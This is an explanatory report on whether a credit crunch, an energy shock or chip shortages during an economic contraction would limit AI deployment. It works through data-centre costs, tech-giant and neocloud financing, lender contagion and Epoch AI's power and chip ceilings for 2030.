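# Whether energy and capital shortages in an economic contraction would limit AI deployment

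## What deploying AI at scale requires, and how a contraction could limit it

Deploying artificial intelligence at scale means running AI models for millions of people and businesses at once, while developing better models to replace them. Both activities depend on data centres, which are warehouses full of specialised chips. The largest use as much electricity as a city. Building these data centres and supplying them with chips and power is called the build-out. It costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and lenders supply a growing share of the money. A contraction (a period of falling economic output, whatever the cause) could therefore affect AI through its lenders and energy suppliers as well as its customers. How much that would limit AI is disputed, and events have not settled the question. By December 2026 lenders had grown much warier of AI projects and fuel had become expensive,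 but the US economy was still growing.

### From money to service

Deploying AI at scale begins with capital spending, which is money that companies put into long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power plants, as opposed to running costs. Most of it comes from the tech giants that build most AI data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle. Younger companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.

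Most of the capital for an AI data centre goes on computing hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that a data centre typically costs $44 billion for each gigawatt of power that reaches the servers. A gigawatt is roughly the demand of a million American homes. Of the $44 billion, $30 billion goes on hardware and $14 billion on the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labour and land.

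Once AI chips have power and cooling, they can supply computing work, or compute. Companies divide compute between training, which makes a model, and inference, which runs the finished model for users, for example when a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent writes a program. Many of the same chips can do both jobs, so their owners can move them from one to the other. Epoch AI's 2025 study *AI in 2030* reports that the largest training runs each occupied only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while they lasted, and that a model's lifetime of inference would probably need about as much compute as its training did. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that three of the best-known developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025.

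Epoch AI converted the upfront cost of a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment into a yearly sum, to make it easier to compare with the running cost. It multiplied the price of each asset by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require and n is the asset's life in years. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 billion of servers costs about $240 million a year. In total, the data centre costs $8.5 billion a year.

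Electricity is a small part of that yearly cost. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71% of capacity and a further 14% of power for cooling and other overheads. Those assumptions imply about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, costing about $590 million, or 7% of the total. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein assumed a much higher price, 15 cents, and still put electricity at only $1.3 billion a year, against $7.9 billion for depreciation, the yearly loss in the equipment's value (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). The working life of the chips affects the total far more. Epoch AI's yearly figure would rise to about $13 billion if they lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if they lasted seven.

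### The size of the build-out

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments totalling $720–740 billion in 2026, according to company forecasts compiled in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Fitzgerald counted more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. These figures exclude Oracle. The four companies have so far given no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google foresees a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a trillion dollars that year. S&P Global Ratings gives a higher forecast in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), but it covers six companies: these four, Oracle and SpaceX. The research firm TrendForce forecasts spending by hyperscalers (companies that run data centres on this scale), including Chinese companies but not SpaceX.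 Its forecast, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, is $957 billion for 2026 and over $1.5 trillion for 2027. Much of the gap between these forecasts comes from the choice of companies.

Estimates of AI investment as a share of US output vary for a similar reason. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) put American investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), or $840 billion a year. Some of that investment would have happened without AI, since offices buy computers anyway. Furman measured the excess over the 2015–2022 trend at 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a related method and estimates 1.4% for the first quarter, double the earlier level.

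The tech giants' accounts are only a rough measure of AI investment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by three Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), points out that the accounts include investment unrelated to AI and miss much of the capacity the companies lease from others. Even so, the trend is clearly upward. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports that these companies' capital spending rose from 0.3% of US GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and that the consensus forecast for 2027 to 2029 is about 3% of GDP a year.

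A single AI data centre can now cost tens of billions of dollars. As of November 2026, the largest by power was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists its computing equipment alone at about 1,037 megawatts; the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, was second at 946 megawatts and cost an estimated $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt.

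Bernstein estimates that a 1-gigawatt data centre costs $34.6–39.5 billion, depending on the chips, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Epoch AI estimates $44 billion if the gigawatt covers only power for the servers, and about $30 billion if it also covers cooling and everything else on the site.

Adding compute involves a lead time, the period between deciding to build something and being able to use it. At the large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, construction up to the first gigawatt took, or was due to take, between 1 and 3.6 years after planning.

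### Four events that can happen separately

Talk of an "AI crash" often conflates a fall in share prices, a credit crunch, a recession and an energy shock, but any of them can occur without the others. The United States had an energy shock without a recession in the third quarter of 2026, when fuel prices soared but the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, on the first official estimate, which statisticians have since raised (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

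A fall in share prices first makes it harder for a company to raise new money from shareholders, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. Young companies without profits need that new money far more than Alphabet does. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October 2026, the worst day in the company's history. The fall erased $500 billion of market value, Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Along with the results that set off the fall, Alphabet announced plans for $195–205 billion of capital spending that year and a significant increase the next. Because of that timing, the plans are only limited evidence that its spending would withstand a fall in share prices, and a slump lasting a year would be a harder test.

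Share prices also affect AI indirectly, because people spend less when they feel poorer. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimated that the AI build-out alone had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, since the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the gains in share prices, the effect was 0.6%. If both the build-out and these gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which is well short of a recession. The model assumes that a bust has roughly the opposite effects of a boom, and Furman warns against taking any one model as the truth.

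A credit crunch is a sharp fall in lenders' willingness to lend, even to borrowers who could repay. It would hit the neoclouds first because they rely on borrowed money. The tech giants used to have little to fear from one because they could pay for construction out of profits, but their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, has shrunk quickly. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had $62 billion of it over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. S&P Global Ratings expects free cash flow to be negative at all six of the companies it follows in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

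A recession affects AI's customers before its suppliers. Businesses that are losing sales look for subscriptions to cancel, so revenue from inference may fall while data centers are still being built. Some firms might instead buy more AI to save on wages, so it is uncertain whether revenue would fall or rise overall.

An energy shock can raise the price of electricity or cause a shortage, and the two have very different consequences for data centres. In Epoch AI's cost model, doubling the electricity price would add about 7% to a data centre's yearly cost. More expensive capital would have a larger effect. For servers with a five-year life, a rise in the required return from 6% to 10% lifts the capital recovery factor from 0.237 to 0.264, which adds 11% to the yearly cost of the servers, the data centre's largest expense. In a shortage, chips without electricity produce nothing, however much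 the operator is willing to pay. The builders of Colossus 2 installed gas turbines to get power quickly, and a site like that needs a supply of gas as well as money. Expensive fuel can also feed inflation and lead central banks to raise interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive.

### What it would mean to limit AI

A contraction might reduce the use of existing models, slow the growth of computing capacity, or slow the improvement of the most capable models. Someone who says that a crash would "stop AI" could mean any of these, and a crash could have some of these effects without the others.

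The use of existing models is the hardest part of AI deployment for supply shortages to reduce. Once a company has paid for its chips, it gains by running them as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. The same is true for creditors who take over a bankrupt neocloud's chips. Use would fall if customers left or the power failed, but a halt to construction would not by itself shut down chips that are already running.

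Growth in capacity is much more exposed to a contraction than existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the installed base, meaning all AI chips already bought and working, grew 2.6-fold in a year. For every 100 units of compute at the start of that year, there were 260 at the end, so the year's purchases added 160. If companies bought another 160 units the following year, the base would grow by 62%, compared with 160% under the old trend. If they bought half as much, it would grow by 31%. If they bought nothing, it would stay at 260 units until chips began to wear out, and Google estimates a useful life of about six years for most of its servers. Even a severe cut in purchases would therefore leave more compute in the world than before, though much less than companies had planned on.

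A drop in spending would not prove that lenders were to blame. Soto and colleagues note that companies might also spend less because they had built enough or expected a lower return. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other firms delivered capacity late.

The pace of improvement at the frontier is harder to infer from either of these. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As of mid-2026, the time horizon for software tasks had been doubling every several months. If one training run needs only a few percent of the world's chips, a developer in a stagnant market could keep enlarging its runs for a while by moving chips from serving customers to training. A developer short of cash might instead move chips from training to serving paying users, which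 would sustain use but slow progress. Estimating how closely progress follows compute requires models of AI research.

### Why forecasters care

Many AI forecasts assume that investment will keep rising. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, is a clear example. The compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continued, the leading models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, and the data centres to train one would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI adds the condition "As long as investment keeps growing". It lists investor sentiment among the factors that could most credibly break the trend, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how AI research works.

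Rising investment yields more capable models, and the prospect of more capable models justifies further investment. A contraction could break this cycle even if nothing were wrong with the technology. Investors might also sell if AI revenue grew fast but not as fast as they had counted on, even while the models kept improving. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, have already lost more than half their value twice, in 2018 and 2022. Neither fall ended the growth of AI, but both are a reason not to assume that investment will keep growing indefinitely as it has in the last year or two.

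There are four views on how a contraction would affect AI deployment. Some people expect lenders to withdraw and construction to stall for lack of money. Others expect shortages of electricity, fuel or chips to limit AI however much money companies have. A third group expects efficiency gains to compensate, because each dollar and each chip yields more AI work every year. A fourth expects governments to pay, either by buying AI or by providing a backstop, which is a promise to cover losses or guarantee loans if private funding fails.

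## The case that a credit crunch would stall construction

People who expect lenders to halt the build-out argue that the tech giants used to pay for data centres out of profits, so their own managers decided whether construction went ahead. Now that spending has outgrown those profits, new sites increasingly depend on bond buyers and investment funds, which can refuse the next loan. These lenders rely on a handful of companies for repayment, and AI revenue is still small compared with the spending. If one of those companies cut its plans, lenders might pull back from many projects at once, including some with willing customers. Schmedders (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, and the European Central Bank warned of similar dangers in November.

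### The revenue gap

In a widely quoted estimate from October, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. The capital spending alone is about $7 trillion, with nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and $6 trillion more by the end of 2030. Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion of revenue for the owners over the same period, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026), which would leave a shortfall of at least $4.9 trillion.

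The size of the gap depends on how much of customers' spending on AI reaches the owners of the chips. Many AI companies own few data centres, and Gartner expects the companies that do own them to earn less than half of all AI revenue. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) gives a stricter limit of 30%, since much of the money goes to businesses that sell applications and services on top of the computing. If 30% is the share behind the forecast, raising it to 50% would lift the owners' revenue from $3.6 trillion to $6 trillion and close about half of the gap. The gap also depends on the 12% return. Investors who bought the bonds for one Meta data centre accepted 6.58%, although shareholders, who bear losses first, usually want more.

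Gartner also seems to compare all the spending through 2030 with revenue through 2030, although chips bought in 2030 should still be earning money in 2035. Suppose that spending rises evenly from $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, for a total of $7 trillion, and that the purchases lose their value evenly over six years. They would have lost about $2.6 trillion of their value by the end of 2030. Revenue of $3.6 trillion would cover that loss and leave about $1 trillion toward electricity, staff and interest. Gartner thinks the owners might reach a 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

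The build-out could still make money despite this gap, but suppliers want cash on delivery, so the owners need money from elsewhere in the meantime. Even if they spent all $3.6 trillion of their AI revenue on construction, and nothing on electricity or staff, they would need about $3.4 trillion more from their other profits or from outside investors.

### Who lends, and against what

Two rough estimates put the share of spending that comes from debt at about 40%. Bahure's *The economics of the AI boom*, a personal research page, shows the share that companies pay from their own cash falling from about 100% to about 60% in three years. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) reports a 2025 forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that the tech giants' extra computing needs would cost about $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with 40% of it financed by debt. About $800 billion of that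 debt would be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. Another $200 billion would be ordinary corporate debt, and $150 billion would be bonds backed by bundles of loans or leases.

The tech giants have already borrowed more in the bond market than that forecast allowed for. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) reports that they sold over $200 billion of bonds in the United States alone between January and mid-November 2026, and now rival financial companies as the largest issuers. They account for almost 8% of euro-denominated investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) with more than ten years to run. Buyers have started to charge them higher interest than other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds.

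Some of the assets carry much more debt than the 40% average. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, explains that the tech giants tend to buy chips with their own money, while outside lenders finance buildings and power equipment, often covering 70–80% of the cost. Lenders accept this much debt because the tenant is usually a company with an excellent credit rating. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March, and could not have supported such loans on their own. They benefit from the tech giants' credit because they get much of their computing through them.

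In a typical deal, a tech giant signs a contract to use a data centre that someone else will own. The owner borrows against the promised payments to build it. Under American accounting rules, the tech giant doesn't record the lease as a liability until the data centre goes into use, so several years of commitments can accumulate outside its reported debts. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB put such commitments at more than $4 trillion in mid-2026, well above the liabilities the companies had recorded. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at a different set of companies. Both totals are far above the $970 billion of lease commitments the rating agency Moody's had found at the tech giants earlier in the year.

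Part of the difference comes from what each institution counted. The Federal Reserve's figure includes guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it contracted for. The ECB's sample includes Nvidia and Anthropic as well as Amazon and Microsoft, so the same computing capacity may be counted twice, once when an AI developer promises to rent it and again when a cloud company promises to buy it.

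In a credit crunch, these commitments would protect construction at sites already under way, because the tech giants would have to keep paying for them. But they would also leave the companies with less cash to fund new sites when lenders have withdrawn.

### Hyperion, taken apart

The best-documented deal of this kind financed Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana. The site should have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and begin operating in 2029. Meta owned the whole project at first, then sold 80% to funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture, called Beignet, raised $27 billion of debt in October 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh values the project at around $30 billion, so debt covers about 90% of it. Meta's own debt was about 25% by the equivalent measure, using the book value of its equity.

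Lenders wanted 20 years of predictable rent, while Meta wanted to be able to leave if its needs changed. The contract gives Meta five successive four-year leases, running from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049. At each renewal, Meta may give up all or part of the site, which the venture then puts up for sale. If the price falls below an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. If the minimum were $20 billion and the sale price were $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

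This guarantee gives the lenders most of what a 20-year lease would have, and S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta. They still pay 6.58% a year, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow in its own name. The difference comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds, and Meta pays it through its rent. In return, Meta keeps both the future leases and the guarantee out of its reported liabilities, even though it will certainly owe one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the arrangement helps Meta's share price, because investors value the company more like a software firm than an owner of heavy infrastructure.

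Schmedders cites a debt coverage ratio of 1.12 from Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, meaning the project has $1.12 of income available for every $1 of debt payments due. If income fell by more than about 11% (1 − 1/1.12), it would no longer cover the payments. Hyperion has a single tenant and a contractual rent, so this margin is less alarming than it would be in a business with many customers and changeable sales. Income would fall if Meta gave up part of the site or failed to pay, but not simply because fewer people used Meta's AI. If Meta gave up part of the site, the guarantee would apply. The thin margin mostly shows that the lenders are relying on Meta, much as if they had lent to it directly.

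A credit crunch would also be unlikely to stop Hyperion halfway, because Beignet has already raised the money and bondholders can't demand it back before it is due. Nervous bondholders can only sell their bonds to someone else at a lower price. Pimco, a large bond investor, put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data centre in 2025 and had cut that holding by about half by late October 2026. Such a sale changes who receives the interest but doesn't reduce the money available for construction. *Where Are They Now?* (2026), a PREA Quarterly article on property finance, reports that bonds of this type have pushed back the date by which the industry must refinance its older loans.

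By Epoch AI's estimates, buildings and power equipment for 2 gigawatts of servers would cost about $28 billion, and the hardware to fill them about $60 billion. Beignet's $30 billion therefore appears to cover the site but not most of its chips. Meta would have to buy those later, out of profits or with new loans, and a credit crunch in 2028 could delay it in filling a finished building.

### CoreWeave and the price of a loan

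Neoclouds have much less to fall back on. CoreWeave rents chips to customers on contracts that last several years, and uses the rent to repay the loans that bought the chips. To grow, it has to borrow again. The lenders in one $7.5 billion deal included funds run by the investment firms Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, as well as CDPQ, a Canadian pension manager.

Schmedders notes that Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Microsoft also builds its own data centres, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects a company in that position to move work from rented capacity to its own when demand shrinks. CoreWeave could then lose business even if Microsoft's AI sales dipped only slightly. CoreWeave's contracts protect it while they last, but one of its loans runs about 24 months longer than the average contract backing it.

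A $10 billion loan at 7%, repaid in equal yearly instalments over five years, would require payments of $2.44 billion a year. If the customers' contracts end after three years, the borrower still owes about $4.4 billion and has to earn it by renting out three-year-old chips. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, faster chips displace older ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. Displaced chips can still do useful work, but a lender can't be confident about the rent they would bring in a slump, because other owners would be trying to rent out theirs too.

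Higher interest rates can make a project unviable even while its contracts are still in force. According to abhcm's investor blog post *The AI Infrastructure Cycle Got an Investment-Grade Rating*, CoreWeave's borrowing rate fell from about 15% to less than 6% in under three years, once rating agencies and large institutions accepted its contracts as good security. A credit crunch could reverse much of that fall. The table uses a project that earns $2.73 billion a year after running costs, which gives a coverage ratio of 1.12 on the same $10 billion loan at 7%.

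| Interest rate | Yearly payment on $10 billion | Debt coverage ratio | Largest loan with a ratio of 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $2.44 billion | 1.12 | $10.0 billion |
| 10% | $2.64 billion | 1.04 | $9.2 billion |
| 15% | $2.98 billion | 0.92 | $8.2 billion |

At 15% the project can't meet its payments, even though its customers pay the same amount as before. It could still go ahead with a smaller loan, but its owner would need $1.8 billion more from shareholders, who would probably be reluctant to invest more during a credit crunch. Expensive credit by itself would make projects smaller and rule out the weaker ones. Construction by neoclouds would stop almost completely only if lenders refused to lend at any rate the neoclouds could afford. Loans with rates fixed earlier would cost the same as before, so higher rates would affect new projects and debt that needs refinancing.

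Nvidia has said that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell, which is an unusual protection. It would be very valuable if one customer left for its own reasons. But in a general slump, Nvidia would have to pay for idle capacity while its own chip sales were falling, so lenders may doubt the promise when they most depend on it.

Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to cease independent operations by 2030. It forecasts that spending on this type of rented AI computing will grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most providers to recover their investment before a new generation of chips arrives. Many of these companies would presumably be bought and their chips kept in use, but the industry would lose a group of borrowers willing to build ahead of demand.

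### How losses spread without a default

Lenders can lose money even if every borrower pays on time. The price of a bond falls as soon as buyers think repayment is less certain, and a fund that holds it has to report the lower value to its investors. Schmedders describes how this might begin with a tech giant that reduces its spending plans but honours all its leases. In this scenario, investors mark down the bonds tied to the sites it rents, the debts of the neoclouds it hires and the shares of its suppliers. They lose money on several investments at once, so they become less willing to finance new projects or refinance old ones.

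Meta's deals provide a small example. Meta owns 20% of a second venture, a campus in El Paso, Texas, and funds run by the investment firm BlackRock own the rest. A financing company called Sopaipilla sold about $12.5 billion of bonds to help pay for the campus. When S&P lowered Meta's outlook to negative, a warning that it might cut the rating, it also lowered the outlooks of Sopaipilla and Beignet. An investor who had bought both companies' bonds to spread the risk across sites in two states was in practice relying on Meta's credit for both.

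Many institutions may be in that position without knowing it. The Chicago Booth article describes an investor that holds technology shares, infrastructure funds, private credit, insurers' securities and property debt, and considers itself diversified even though all of these can depend on future demand for AI. A general market downturn can also affect data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh found that shares in listed data-centre landlords used to move about half as much as the stock market as a whole and now move about one for one with it. Over the past three years they have tracked the shares of companies outside AI as closely as those of AI companies. A recession that began in, say, housing could therefore make it harder for these landlords to raise money even if AI sales held up.

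The ECB is more worried about investment funds than about banks. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes euro-area banks as strongly placed to absorb shocks, but notes that they could suffer through their links with funds and other lenders. Colliander reports that American technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of the shares held by non-bank investors in the euro area, depending on the type of investor. Funds that borrow to invest are the most fragile. In July 2026 the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed after its leveraged bets on AI lost money, and the money it managed shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion.

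Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, was calmer about AI debt itself in a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November. She wrote that euro-area investors still held little of it, so a shock would reach them mainly through falling share prices and contagion between markets. The tech giants' bond sales had raised their own borrowing costs but had only small and temporary effects on similar companies. In January a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026) had described the risks to financial stability as moderate, though it expected firms to rely increasingly on debt. These judgements concern the safety of the financial system, and construction could stall without threatening it if enough investors put their money elsewhere.

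Slok (2026) gives a more direct reply in a paper for an ECB conference. He regards bank credit as fragile in a downturn because banks fund long loans with deposits that customers can withdraw overnight. Pension funds and insurers, which finance much of the present build-out, owe money decades from now and have no need to sell in a panic. Slok cites research in which insurers bought when others were selling, which steadied prices. He argues that a data centre that lasts 20 years suits a pension fund that has to pay pensions over the same period.

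That is a good reason to expect fewer forced sales than in 2008, but it applies better to buildings than to chips, which account for most of the spending and wear out or become obsolete much sooner. An insurer that keeps its old bonds can still decline to buy new ones, and that is enough to delay the next site.

### What circular financing adds

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer's purchases of its own products. Suppose a chip maker lends $1 billion to a cloud company, which spends it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $1 billion of sales and the cloud company reports that it is expanding, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If users later rent the chips, the cloud company repays the loan, and the arrangement is ordinary supplier credit, which is common in other industries. If they don't, the chip maker has in effect given the chips away.

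AI companies have many ties of this kind. Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which use its chips, and Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, which rents computing from them. According to Lichtenberg, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, a 2026 paper by Puga and five other ECB authors, concludes that such deals inflate the revenue that investors expect from both the chip maker and the company it finances. Some orders exist only because the seller financed the buyer, so lenders can't tell from the order books how many chips the world needs.

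Circular financing would also make a credit crunch worse. A chip maker with falling sales has less to lend to its customers, so they buy fewer chips and its sales fall further. A cloud company that cuts its investment in an AI developer may lose rent, because the developer was counting on that money to pay it. Lenders outside these arrangements would see several of their borrowers weaken at once. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because it depends on what share of sales the suppliers finance, and neither Lagarde nor Van Nieuwerburgh gives that figure.

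When investors value Anthropic more highly, Alphabet and Amazon record a gain on their stakes under "other income". The gain raises their reported profits but provides no cash for construction. Whether the tech giants could keep building without lenders therefore depends on their cash rather than their reported profits.

### Whether the tech giants could pay for it themselves

The usual reply to this argument is that the companies at its centre are among the richest in history. Gartner has doubts about returns, but says the companies' large and varied revenues could plausibly sustain AI investment for years. The Chicago Booth article calls their conventional debts manageable. If the companies could no longer borrow, they could stop buying back shares and cut dividends before cancelling any data centres.

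Cutting dividends and share buybacks would free up little money compared with what the companies now spend. Companies calculate free cash flow before paying for either, so it already shows how much they could divert. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $62 billion for the latest twelve months. The four had more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, so $62 billion would cover less than a month at that pace. Colliander reports that free cash flow has turned negative this year at most of the tech giants. The combined figure could still be positive if one or two companies generated enough cash to offset the rest, and Fitzgerald's twelve months also include part of 2025, when spending was lower.

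Still, a positive total means that the four companies' operations paid for everything they spent on long-lived assets over those twelve months, so a complete stop to lending would not by itself have forced them to build less. It would threaten their planned growth. Fitzgerald forecasts that their capital spending will be roughly $270 billion higher in 2027 than in 2026. If their operating cash flow stayed flat, they would be at least $200 billion short, even after ending all dividends and buybacks. They could draw on savings, and their operations may well bring in more cash next year. In a recession, though, their operations might bring in less, since Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which businesses cut early.

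Leased sites would suffer sooner. Bahure estimates that including data centres financed outside the companies' own accounts raises 2026 spending from $646 billion to $786 billion. If lenders abandoned all these projects and the companies replaced none of them, total construction would fall by about 18%. A tech giant could rescue the sites it wanted most by borrowing in its own name, as Meta could have done for Hyperion at a lower rate. But the ECB expects that if earnings disappointed, the debts behind leased sites would gradually appear on the tech giants' balance sheets and worsen their credit ratings. Hyperion's first lease begins in 2029, and Meta's lenders would see it in the company's accounts from then on.

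## The case that electricity, fuel and chips would set the limit

Even a company that could borrow without limit would need chips, fuel, and either a grid connection or its own generators. The argument that these would run short has a strong and a moderate version. In the strong version, scarce energy causes a lasting contraction and leaves too little energy for AI. The moderate version is only that power grids, turbine factories and chip plants can't expand as fast as AI companies want, however much they offer to pay.

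### Energy scarcity as a cause of contraction

In *Electricity Price Squeeze*, the resource writer Richard Heinberg (2025) writes of energy that "in effect, it is the economy, since doing anything requires it". He argues that data centres use about as much electricity whatever the price, so when power runs short, households and other businesses have to cut back. Families then buy less, firms raise their prices and the whole economy slows. Heinberg thinks future electricity price spikes could do as much damage as the oil embargoes of the 1970s. He expects natural gas, the main fuel in American power stations, to become more expensive as exports grow, and he cites a forecast that US shale gas production will peak between 2027 and 2030.

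In *What has gone wrong with the economy?* (2025), Gail Tverberg, who blogs about resource limits, argues from physics that economies, like living things, must keep taking in energy to survive. Tverberg points out that the world's energy supply has barely kept up with its population since 2008. *2026: Expect a very uneven world economic downturn* adds an argument about debt. While energy was cheap, output grew fast enough for borrowers to pay their interest. Once companies have used up the fuel that is cheapest to extract, growth slows, governments and firms borrow to keep it going, and eventually they can't repay. AI needs a great deal of electricity, water and debt, so Tverberg expected that its "rapid growth spurt will seize up" starting in 2026.

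AI investment kept growing fast in 2026, contrary to Tverberg's forecast. Tverberg also expected oil to get cheaper that year as poorer people could afford less of it, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it expensive. Because a war caused that price rise, it is not a fair test of a theory about depletion. The more serious problem is that Heinberg expects scarcity to raise prices and Tverberg expects it to lower them, so it is hard to say which prices would count against the theory.

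The theory also assumes that output closely follows energy use. But if energy use per person has hardly grown since 2008, as Tverberg says, the world has still raised its output per person by getting more from each unit of energy. Growth in services needs especially little energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that an economic boost from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035.

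Data centres use a small share of the world's energy. In 2025 they used slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), and electricity is about a fifth of all the energy people use, so data centres used roughly 0.3% of the total. If their share of electricity doubles to 3% by 2030, as the IEA expects, they would still need only about 0.6% of all energy. A general energy shortage would limit AI only if AI companies lost the competition for that small amount, and in Heinberg's own argument they win it at everyone else's expense.

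Events in 2026 are also evidence against a lasting energy-driven contraction. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* that the IEA's main long-term scenarios changed little despite the shock. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. Many governments have responded to expensive fuel by electrifying more of their economies. This reduces their dependence on oil and gas, but it also means they compete with data centres for transformers and grid connections.

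Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine* makes a related argument about materials. It quotes Craig Tindale, a former infrastructure executive at Oracle, who warns that a whole supply chain can fail when one component is missing. The article estimates that each gigawatt of AI data centres needs 30,000 tons of copper. At that rate, 25 gigawatts would need 750,000 tons, only about 3% of the world's annual mine output, so builders could probably get it by paying more. Tindale's warning applies better to inputs without a substitute, such as the helium that cools chip-making machines. But chip makers got through the 2026 helium disruption with stocks, recycling and long-term contracts.

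### Epoch AI's ceilings for power and chips

The moderate version is easier to quantify. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four possible constraints on training: electricity, chip production, data, and unavoidable delays inside the computation. For each, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030, the share a single developer could obtain, and the largest training run that share would support. They assumed that a run would last two to nine months. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much compute as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

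| Constraint | What one developer might obtain by 2030 | Largest run, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts | 500–15,000 |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2–45 gigawatts | 1,000–100,000 |
| Chips | equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 5,000–250,000 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text, images or video) | 3,000–10 million |
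| Delays inside the computation | not applicable | 150,000–5 million |

Epoch AI estimated the power a training run would need by scaling up from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips. Those chips needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run in line with the trend for 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would double the work done per watt, and the run would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving roughly 200 times the power of Llama's run, or about 6 gigawatts.

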